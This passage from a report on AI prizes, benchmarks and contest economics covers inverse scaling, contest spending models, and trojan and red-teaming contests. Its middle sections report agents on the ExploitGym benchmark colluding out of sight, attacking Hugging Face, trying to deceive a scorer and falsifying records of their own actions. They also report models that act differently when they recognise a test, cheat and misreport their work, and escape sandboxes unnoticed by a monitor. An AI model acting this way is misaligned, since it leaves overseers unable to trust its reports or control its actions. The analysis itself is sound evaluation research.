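The negative correlation for sycophancy is an example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize to collect important tasks with this property. They reasoned that such tasks could reveal flaws in language model training that more data and computing would make worse.

The prize pool was $250,000, with a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. Entrants submitted close to 100 tasks over two rounds. The organisers ran them on several families of models of increasing size, including some that entrants could not use. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none won a second or grand prize.

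One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and asked for the first digit of π. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4, apparently because they knew the usual value better. Another winning task, called hindsight neglect, described a bet and asked whether taking it had been the right decision. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. Larger models tended to infer that any winning bet was a good one, so they misjudged a bad bet that happened to win.

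Several trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion weights, trained with five times as much computation as any in the contest. They reported that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell as models grew but rose again in the largest, and on the remaining task it improved with size. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on hindsight neglect.

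Wei and colleagues suggest that such a task contains an easier task that acts as a distraction. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the easier one, such as recalling the usual value of π, so they give the wrong answer more consistently than they would by guessing. Large models can follow the actual instruction.

McKenzie and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper that scaling trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than people had thought. A safety problem that worsens across four model sizes may disappear in the fifth, and one that is improving may return. The contest was still useful because it produced the tasks that exposed these reversals, but a benchmark chosen because capable models fail it can become an ordinary capability test within a year.

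### Agents that studied the scorer

Goodhart's law usually describes people who aim at a measure. In July 2026 the models themselves did so.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent exploits a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieves hidden data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

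Many of these agents had impossible tasks because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included flaws that did not allow the required attack. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the proof without solving the task, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof improperly. They then spent much of their effort learning how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face, more than stealing answer keys. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications of the agents' own actions.

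Cotra compared the incident to students stealing an answer key, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Unlike those students, the agents already had an answer, a proof, but expected a check that it might not pass. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with the proof they had.

The finding about motive is based on a large but imperfect record. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Still, the messages and written reasoning of the agents under investigation give more direct evidence of motive than a score could.

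OpenAI responded with a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for OpenAI's next major model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Taken at face value, this is a large improvement in less than two months.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, was much more cautious about its own tests. In a passage quoted by the AI newsletter Transformer, Apollo wrote that because the model so often recognised an evaluation, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a statement to its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability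 across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it. It would do no harm if models behaved the same way regardless, a property that the forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Without invariance, a test result mixes two kinds of behaviour:

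measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 11%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. Misbehaviour seems to have dropped by almost two-thirds, although users would notice no difference.

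Models have recognised tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such awareness has influenced alignment test results. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that, in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of whether such beliefs made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

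*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one such estimate, from a small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2. In a staged situation where it could cheat, the model did so 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

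On the whole set of staged tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. peralice then read some of the transcripts and found Fable 5.2 misreporting which numbers its own code used, which cast doubt on what had looked like a breakthrough in honesty. The model also exploited a badly designed task in an established programming benchmark. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison with the added line covers one environment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the episode shows how a model could top a safety leaderboard mainly by recognizing staged tests.

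OpenAI's next release continued the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, although it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean alignment has got worse, because the more tests a model recognises, the more its scores overstate its alignment. This assumes that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The Fable 5.2 result fits that assumption, but a model that thinks nothing is real might also behave worse. Mowshowitz also worries that the model might deliberately fail tests of dangerous biological skills, where a low score is reassuring.

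Evaluators have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to tell whether it suspects it is being tested, and this is becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

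凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

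The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats its decline as a serious problem because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

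### Why worn-out capability tests are easier to replace

Capability benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses automatic tests to check whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them.

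Cheating can also distort measures of capability. METR found that its estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Companies also distort results by re-running tests under different conditions to get better scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that benchmaxxing is good for marketing. They also complained that the GPT-6 Astra system card omitted even the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test for false statements.

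Once every leading model scores above 90% on a capability test, a company can't use the test to show that its model is the best, so it wants a harder one. Customers can check scores against their own experience, and they soon notice if a high-scoring model writes bad code. Replacement isn't always quick (SWE-bench Verified lasted about a year and a half), but several parties notice when a capability test stops being informative, and they have a reason to act.

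When a model shows no misbehaviour on a safety test, the result looks like success, and the developer has little commercial reason to look for a harder test that would make the model appear worse. The failures that matter most may be rare or hidden, so users can't easily tell if the score is wrong either, and the first clear sign may be an incident.

This is roughly what happened in 2026, when OpenAI built a new safety test quickly, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Evaluation awareness also makes a safety test harder to replace than a capability test. A new coding test needs harder problems, which a model still has to solve even if it knows it is being tested, but a new safety test has to resemble ordinary use so closely that the model can't tell it is a test. Each generation of models is better at recognizing tests.

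## Who gains from entering: prize money, outside rewards and costs

AI companies want new capability tests because a good score helps them sell their models. This commercial interest also affects how many teams enter a contest and how much they spend on it. Prize money is often a small part of what a team could gain, so a safety contest and a capability contest with equal prizes may attract very different amounts of work.

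### The entry condition

A team that cares only about money should enter a contest when

p × (M + R) > c

where p is its chance of winning, M is the prize, R is the outside reward that comes with winning (such as investment, customers or reputation) and c is the cost of taking part. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning $1 million and would have to spend $200,000. Its expected winnings are $100,000, so it should stay out. If a win would also bring $2 million in new business, the expected gain is $300,000 and the team should enter.

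The chance of winning depends on what everyone else spends. A standard model, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, treats a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. Let n equal teams compete for a total value V = M + R. If team i spends xᵢ and all the teams together spend X, team i's chance of winning is xᵢ/X and its expected profit is

V × xᵢ/X − xᵢ

An extra dollar raises the team's chance by (X − xᵢ)/X². The team keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, so V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. Equal teams spend equal amounts, which means X = n·xᵢ, and solving for xᵢ gives

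spending per team = V (n − 1)/n², and total spending = V (n − 1)/n

With ten teams and a $1 million prize, each team spends $90,000, for a total of $900,000. If the winner also gains an outside reward of $9 million, each team spends $900,000, for a total of $9 million, while the sponsor still pays only $1 million.

In this model, total spending never exceeds the value at stake. If teams together spend more than the prize money, they must expect some other reward or be too optimistic about their chances.

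Many contestants gain something even if they lose, such as skills or technology they can sell. If every dollar of effort returns 50 cents in this way, the net cost of effort halves and teams spend twice as much. Ten teams would then spend a total of $1.8 million competing for a $1 million prize that brings the winner no other reward.

### Spending above the purse

Rethink Priorities' review of prizes collects estimates of what contestants spent on several of them. The last column of the table applies the model to these estimates, assuming that losers gain nothing from their work.

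| Prize | Spending per dollar of prize money | Smallest outside reward that would explain it, per dollar of prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Agricultural Society of England, 1839–1939 | $3 | $2 |
| Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge | $10 | $9 |
| Ansari XPRIZE, for a private spacecraft | $10 or $40 | $9 or $39 |
| DARPA driving race | $50 | $49 |

The two figures for the Ansari XPRIZE come from different studies and differ by a factor of four, so none of these ratios is precise. The DARPA estimate dates from 2004, when the purse was $1 million, and would mean that teams spent about $50 million on a race that nobody won. Rethink Priorities did not check the figures and suspects that researchers prefer to study successful prizes. It guesses that a typical prize of at least $100,000 attracts two to ten times its value in private money.

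### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $30 million, including $20 million for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. It began in 2007 with 29 teams, according to Physics Today's *Google Lunar X Prize hopefuls struggle to lift off* (2018). Five were left when it expired in March 2018 without a winner.

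People often cite this contest as proof that even an unclaimed prize can attract a lot of spending. The claim is based on a January 2018 statement in which XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, said the teams and the companies owning them had raised more than $300 million from sponsors, government contracts and investors. XPRIZE did not say in that statement how much they spent on their entries. It now puts private investment at more than $420 million, without explaining the increase.

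At least $90 million of the money went to a company with broader plans, the Japanese firm ispace, which owned a team called Hakuto. The space journalist Mike Wall reported that ispace raised that sum to help it exploit resources on the Moon. Hakuto had no lander of its own. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Google's Lunar X Prize competition ends with no winner* (2018), it was counting on a ride with TeamIndus, an Indian competitor that was short of money.

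The contest still fits the model fairly well. In the model, 29 equal teams competing for a $30 million purse spend about $29 million in total. Excluding ispace's $90 million, the teams spent more than that if they put at least a seventh of the remaining money into their entries, which seems likely for companies building spacecraft.

Later events are better evidence that the teams had other reasons to compete. In April 2018 the foundation reopened the race without a cash prize, and its founder said that at least five teams still had launch contracts, according to *X Prize Is Relaunching a Private Moon Race Without Google* (2018). SpaceIL, an Israeli team, launched its lander in 2019, a year after the purse expired. The lander crashed while trying to land, and SpaceIL received a $1 million award for the attempt. XPRIZE's *A NEW ERA* adds that Astrobotic, another former team, won a NASA contract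 worth $79.5 million, almost four times the grand prize.

XPRIZE suggests that its teams helped inspire NASA's use of private landers. The foundation is not a neutral judge, and the prospect of NASA contracts may instead have drawn companies into the race.

However, a large outside reward did not produce a winner. The foundation blamed difficulties with fundraising, technology and regulation. In a 2011 dissertation on the contest, summarised by Rethink Priorities, Kay found that raising money could distract teams from building their craft. Entrants told him that they cared more about visibility, prestige and the market for their technology than about the cash, although the cash helped to publicise the contest.

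### The Konwinski Prize

The Konwinski Prize shows that prize money can be too small for the people most able to win it. In December 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million for the first open-source AI system to solve 90% of the problems on a new version of SWE-bench, which tests how well AI systems repair real software. The organisers would collect the test problems after the entry deadline, so that no system could have seen the answers in training (Konwinski, 2024, *Konwinski Prize*).

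The first round attracted 616 teams. The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. When the prize launched, the best system on the public SWE-bench had scored 55%. The gap between these scores doesn't show exactly how much seeing the answers helps, because the problems were different and the prize excluded closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

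For a company that could reach 90%, the prize money was trivial. Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, quotes an online commenter who thought such a system would be "worth several orders of magnitude more". The rules also reduced the outside reward, because a winner had to use open code and open weights and so could not keep its system to itself. The $1 million prize would cover at most a thousandth of the full cost of training a leading model, which Konwinski has since put in the billions of dollars (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, 2026).

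The sums were different for a hobbyist. Kaggle supplied computing, and the best entry would earn at least $50,000 whatever it scored. Under the model, 616 equal teams competing only for $50,000 would each have spent about $81. Even if they had all expected somebody to win the full $1 million, each would have spent only about $1,620. Many teams surely put in more than $81 worth of time, presumably because they enjoyed the problem, wanted to learn or hoped to be noticed.

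Konwinski told Albergotti that he mainly wanted "to get people to stay up late" working on the problem, and by that standard 616 teams was a good result. He repeated the $1 million offer when the round closed in March 2025 (*K Prize round one closed; what's next*), but his blog had announced no winner by the end of July 2026. By then, AI companies had made great progress on coding for commercial reasons.

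### What research on prizes has found

There is little research on inducement prizes, and Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to measure their effect on innovation itself. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined about 15,000 entries to the Royal Agricultural Society's yearly competitions and found that one additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents. Rethink Priorities trusts the direction of this effect but doubts that we can learn much about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery.

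Sigurdson's 2021 dissertation compared scientists who took part in DARPA's 2005 race with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more co-authors per year. The review did not establish whether the extra collaboration led to more or better inventions.

The evidence for recognition prizes is stronger. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 scientific prizes and compared topics whose researchers had won with similar topics whose researchers had not. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more new researchers. Some of this difference may arise because prize committees choose topics that are already about to grow, and matching topics on their past record can only partly correct for that.

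Several studies in the review found that medals motivated people more than money did, and that larger purses were only weakly related to effort. The contest model may explain this. If a prize is worth $1 million and the outside reward $9 million, doubling the prize raises total spending by only 10%, whereas with no outside reward it would double spending. Money should therefore matter more in safety contests than in most contests researchers have studied.

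The AI Alignment Prize does not support that prediction, since entries kept falling when its organisers doubled the prize money for the last round. But even the larger sum may have been too little to cover the cost of serious research.

In a software contest with 184 participants, giving all the prize money to the winner produced more novel work than dividing it. Another study found the same, but also that people who won nothing tried less hard in the next contest. As the model predicts, a study of about 10,000 programming contests found that participants tried less hard when they faced more competitors. Contests with many entrants still did better on problems where nobody knew which approach would work, which describes most of alignment.

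The review expresses only medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation. It recommends prizes where the goal is clear, the method is unknown and the market offers too little reward. Zorina Khan's historical research gives a reason for the last condition. She found that inventors with valuable ideas tended to skip prizes and sell their inventions, leaving the prizes to people with worse ideas.

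A weak market for safety work is a good reason to offer a prize, because the best researchers have less to gain by going elsewhere. But it also means the prize money has to provide nearly all the reward, so a sponsor may need to offer far more than the $1 million or $2 million that DARPA offered for the desert races to attract the same effort.

### Who would buy a safety method

A trojan detector has plausible customers, since many companies use models that strangers have trained. But a company that scans a model and finds nothing can't easily tell whether the detector is good or useless, so it has little reason to pay extra for quality. The main buyer so far has been the US government, through the TrojAI programme.

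Only the few companies that train leading models could be large buyers of an alignment method. Their customers want models that follow instructions, so they want this too and already employ people to work on it. An outsider who publishes a better method has usually given it away, because any company can then use it. The review cites a survey in which participants in online science contests feared that others would exploit the knowledge they disclosed. An outsider is more likely to gain a reputation or a job than income from sales.

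People sometimes work on safety problems for little money. Delaney says the prize money for Jane Street's trojan puzzle was $50,000. With about 100 entrants, the model predicts that each would spend about $495, yet Kruger worked on the puzzle for six weeks. Delaney therefore recommends interesting problems and well-known sponsors. This is a cheap way to raise the outside reward, though it favours work that makes a good puzzle.

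### Why attackers are easier to pay

AI companies already pay outsiders to attack their models. One example is the Arena, a website run by the security company Gray Swan, where people compete for money by trying to get AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a new version opened in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest, Gray Swan's largest so far. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. The contest tested whether AI agents obey instructions that an outsider has planted in material they read.

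The sponsors have a commercial interest in the answer because their customers want to let agents browse the web and act for them, and a hijacked agent could harm those customers directly. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards.

Organisers can easily reward a successful attack because they can check what the model did. A defender has to show that no attack works, so organisers would have to wait, pay capable attackers to test the defence and decide when to stop.

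Attacking a model can also take less time than defending one. In the Arena's first contest, in 2024, skilled entrants could usually break the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Someone with a free weekend therefore had a fair chance of winning something. A defender may need months of work and access to a model's weights, and only the company that owns the model can put the defence into use.

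An attacker also sells information about a flaw in one product, which its maker can act on immediately. The maker may fix only that flaw and not the underlying weakness, so paying for attacks does not necessarily produce better defences. Still, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says models have become much harder to break since 2024.

That improvement has made entering less attractive, because attacks now take more technical skill and effort and are less likely to succeed. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. The site's community, measured by its chat channel, has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people engaged.

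Divided equally among all 15,000 people in that community, $300,000 would be $20 each, and the average would still be low if only a small part of them competed. Gray Swan has added outside rewards, including beginners' exercises, training certificates and, for the best performers, invitations to join paid testing work. These rewards exist because AI companies buy attacks all year round. There was no comparable business for a winner of the ELK prize to join.

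### Could the law create buyers?

The lack of buyers may be temporary. Laws could require developers to test models for trojans or hidden misbehaviour, courts could make developers pay for harm their models cause, and insurers could charge less for models that pass a trusted test. Any of these would give companies a reason to buy safety methods.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $500 million in damages. A method that halves the risk is worth $2.5 million to that developer every year, which is more than almost any safety prize has offered. Khan makes a similar argument about climate change, preferring a proper price on carbon emissions to a large prize for removing carbon from the air.

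This argument is strong for harms that people can see and trace, but weaker for the failures that worry alignment researchers most. A company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. An insurer needs some record of past losses to set a price, and there is none for events that have never happened.

Legal requirements also create demand for any method that passes inspection. If the required test is poor, developers will buy the cheapest method that passes it, and a better method will earn its seller nothing extra. The law can therefore supply the missing buyers, but someone still has to devise a good test.

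### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

A sponsor can also lower a team's cost of entering. A grant, which Delaney calls push funding, pays for work in advance, while a prize, or pull funding, pays for results. The team in the first example had a 10% chance of winning $1 million and a cost of $200,000. With a $120,000 grant it would enter, because its own cost would fall to $80,000, which is less than its expected prize of $100,000.

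This solution is costly. With ten such teams, the sponsor would pay $1.2 million in grants and $1 million for the prize, a total of $2.2 million. It could attract the same teams by raising the prize to slightly over $2 million, and would then pay nothing if everyone failed. But that works only if each team can find $200,000 and accept a 90% chance of losing it. Delaney points out that many researchers can't finance themselves this way or won't take the risk, and suggests combining grants and prizes.

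DARPA did something close to this in the AI Cyber Challenge, when it paid $2 million to each of the seven semi-final winners a year before the final. Intermediate prizes can also reduce duplicated work. Competitors have a reason to hide early results from one another, so several teams may solve the same problem separately. Delaney proposes paying for partial results on condition that the winners share them.

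He also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast should prefer prizes, because they can keep the money invested until someone wins. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor earns a higher return than the researchers could. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year, so the donor gains nothing by waiting.

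An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a fixed price if somebody makes one that meets a stated standard. It supplies the customers that a safety method lacks. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and five governments promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. A firm that promised 20 million of the 200 million doses needed each year would get a tenth of the fund, or $150 million.

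By 2016 there was enough vaccine for more than 50 million children a year. However, the vaccine already existed when the scheme began, so the results show that such a promise can expand production but don't show whether it can produce an invention. Critics also thought the scheme was expensive, and one estimate put its cost at $4,722 per child's life saved.

Delaney thinks this kind of promise would best suit hardware, such as devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. An engineer can specify what the device must do, and a buyer can count how many arrive. A promise to buy 1,000 trojan scans would be harder to write. The sponsor would have to define a working scan, probably by testing detectors on planted trojans, and could pay for 1,000 scans that detect only trojans like the planted ones.

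## What contests did for the people and institutions around them

The people a contest brings together may work on its subject for decades after the sponsor pays out the prize money. Their later careers are part of the contest's results, and by this measure the famous capability challenges have achieved much more than the safety challenges.

### Where the winners went

DARPA's 2004 desert race had no winner, but it brought university engineers together with off-road racers and backyard mechanics. The agency announced a second race the day after the first ended, which gave teams a reason to stay together. Ten years later, an officer quoted by DARPA credited the 2004 race with creating a community.

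Google later hired leaders of the winning teams. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, started the company's self-driving project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, joined him, as did Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. The project became Waymo in 2016.

Several rival companies came from the same group of people. Urmson co-founded Aurora, and Bryan Salesky, another member of the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022. Levandowski co-founded a truck company that Uber bought. TORC Robotics, which had finished the Urban Challenge, later worked on driverless vehicles for the Marine Corps.

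The races also produced equipment that anyone could buy. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the desert races and then built a spinning laser scanner. Most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one.

The route from ImageNet into industry was shorter. The three members of the Toronto team set up a company, which Google bought in March 2013, less than six months after the contest. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Matthew Zeiler founded Clarifai, which won in 2013. The 2014 winners already worked at Google, and the 2015 winners at Microsoft. By then, companies used the contest more to show what their own staff could do than to find unknown researchers.

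CASP produced a standing community of predictors and assessors more than it produced companies. The breakup of the AlphaFold team shows how little that community depends on any one entrant. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Other members went to work on Google's Gemini models or joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the team by the end of July. Outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of its work.

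In 2024 a large majority of CASP's contestants used some version of AlphaFold, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, and the best of them did slightly better than AlphaFold alone. A leader of the Nankai and Tianjin team, which did well in 2026, told Mao and Yang that the team's models are already used to screen antibody drugs.

### Winners of safety contests

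Safety contests have no comparable family tree, partly because organisers seldom publish what became of their winners. The winners whose careers are easy to trace mostly joined AI companies and research groups rather than founding new firms. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the ELK prize, later joined Anthropic. Alex Turner, who shared the top honours in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, went to Google DeepMind. Jacob Hilton, another ELK winner, joined the Alignment Research Center and helped organise its White-Box Estimation Challenge.

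The prizes may have had little to do with these good outcomes for the field. Marks and Turner were already training as researchers, and Hilton was working at OpenAI. All three are also easy to trace because they stayed in the field. Winners who went back to unrelated jobs leave no such record, so a list of successful alumni makes any contest look more effective than it was.

One contest treated building a community as its main purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* describes a 2024 competition, organised with Google DeepMind and several universities, to build language-model agents that cooperate. Of the 25 agents in the final evaluation, 15 did better than the organisers' best example. The top three places went to a doctoral student at Korea University, an independent entrant and a developer at two small companies, so the contest evidently reached people outside the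 main AI laboratories. A better test of community building than the scores would be whether these people kept working on cooperation, but the announcement came only three months after the event, too early to tell.

### Counting participants on one basis

Organisers count participation in different ways, and the resulting differences in the counts can be larger than the effects people want to measure. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to ARC Prize 2025, or about ten per team. CodaLab, the website that hosted the Trojan Detection Challenges, lists people who registered, whether or not they submitted anything.

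| Track of the Trojan Detection Challenge | Registered participants |
|---|---|
| 2022, telling trojaned networks from clean ones | 175 |
| 2022, naming the label that the trigger produces | 72 |
| 2022, planting trojans that escape detection | 66 |
| 2022, locating the trigger | 53 |
| 2023, finding triggers, smaller model | 188 |
| 2023, red teaming, smaller model | 179 |
| 2023, red teaming, larger model | 128 |
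| 2023, finding triggers, larger model | 121 |

One person could register for several tracks, so adding up the tracks would overstate the total. The four tracks of 2022 add up to 366, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 193 registered teams that year, 70 of which submitted something.

The fairest comparison counts only teams that submitted at least one entry, which makes ARC Prize 2025 about 21 times as large as the 2022 trojan contest (1,455 teams to 70). Using the trojan contest's 193 registered teams instead would lower the ratio to 7.5. The Concordia Contest had 197 participants, but only 25 teams reached its final evaluation.

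Money explains some of this. ARC paid its five best-scoring teams $50,000 in total, which matched the prize pool of the 2022 trojan contest, but it also offered a much larger grand prize that nobody won. Yet average registration per trojan track rose from about 92 in 2022 to 154 in 2023 while the prize pool fell to $30,000. The 2023 contest was about language models, and ChatGPT had come out between the two contests, so the subject may have mattered more than the prize.

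A contest can also reach people who never enter it. Reese and colleagues write that in TrojAI they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", but that researchers around the world used the programme's published datasets to develop new methods. Anyone could download the data without doing the considerable work of entering, so a count of leaderboard entries leaves these researchers out.

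Even CASP's counts are hard to compare over time. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) gives the number of groups in each of the first seven rounds as 35, 70, 98, 163, 215, 228 and 253. The overview of the 2024 round counts 110 research groups, which used 200 methods. The older figures may have counted each automatic program as a separate group, which could explain some of the apparent decline. CASP listed 186 groups at one point in the 2026 season, which is closer to the number of methods in 2024 than to the number of research groups.

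### Did the contests cause the progress?

All three famous contests had good timing. Autonomous driving had received public money for decades before 2004. DARPA itself funded a self-driving land vehicle in the 1980s, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, with people working the pedals.

Slow progress of this kind can't easily explain why the best distance in the desert rose from 7.5 miles to the full 132 miles in 18 months. But the teams also had a second try, when they had already built vehicles and knew what had broken. A grant programme with the same deadline and test might have achieved as much. DARPA has conceded that the effects of its races on the technology are not easy to quantify.

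ImageNet coincided with cheap graphics chips, so neural networks would probably have taken over image recognition within a few years even without the Toronto team's 2012 result. That team trained its network on two cards made for video games. A Swiss group had already used such chips to train convolutional networks that won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, and speech researchers at several companies were turning to neural networks at about the same time. The ImageNet dataset would have been harder to replace, because a network with 60 million weights needs a very large number of labelled photographs. The dataset's creators had started collecting these before they ran a contest, so the dataset and the competition may deserve separate credit.

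CASP had run for 24 years before AlphaFold first appeared. Moult and colleagues described the progress over its first 12 years as enormous, although changes between rounds were often modest. That progress alone does not show how much the contest contributed, but *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* credits AlphaFold's success to the groundwork CASP had laid, including an agreed problem, blind tests and rules that lasted for decades.

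Some direct evidence supports this view. Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind picked protein structure because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded, and could prove this to itself as well as to the world. If he is right, CASP contributed to the breakthrough by attracting an unusually capable entrant. Moult has a stake in CASP, but his account fits what DeepMind says about itself. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice-president of research, as saying that its strategy for nine years was to focus on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. He added that the strategy "has evolved", so a clean test may no longer be enough to attract DeepMind.

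CASP also kept testing contact prediction, which means predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, when the idea was unfashionable. In 2006 Moult and colleagues saw little sign of progress in it, but they kept the category because some contestants were convinced that it would matter in the long run. A sponsor looking only at results might well have dropped it. Contact prediction later became the basis for most of the gains before AlphaFold2.

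But the same contest has not produced a breakthrough for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. RNA became a CASP category in 2022, and a separate series of contests called RNA-Puzzles was already running. In 2024 the best deep-learning methods were still no better than traditional ones. The organisers think the main reason is probably that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are available for training. The protein and RNA contests had much the same rules and many of the same people, so their different results suggest that a good contest is not enough without the data, though RNA had been through only two CASP rounds by then.

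Stronger evidence would need a comparison group, which researchers could get from the cut-offs that contests already use. DARPA's 2005 trials, for example, reduced 43 teams to 23. The teams just above and just below the line were probably about equally good, so later differences in their careers or funding would mostly reflect getting into the race. One race had too few such teams to be conclusive, so researchers would have to pool many contests. Even then, this method would measure only the effect of getting into a contest and could not show what would have happened if the contest had not been held.

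To estimate that, a researcher could compare two similar problems, one of which gets a contest while the other does not:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

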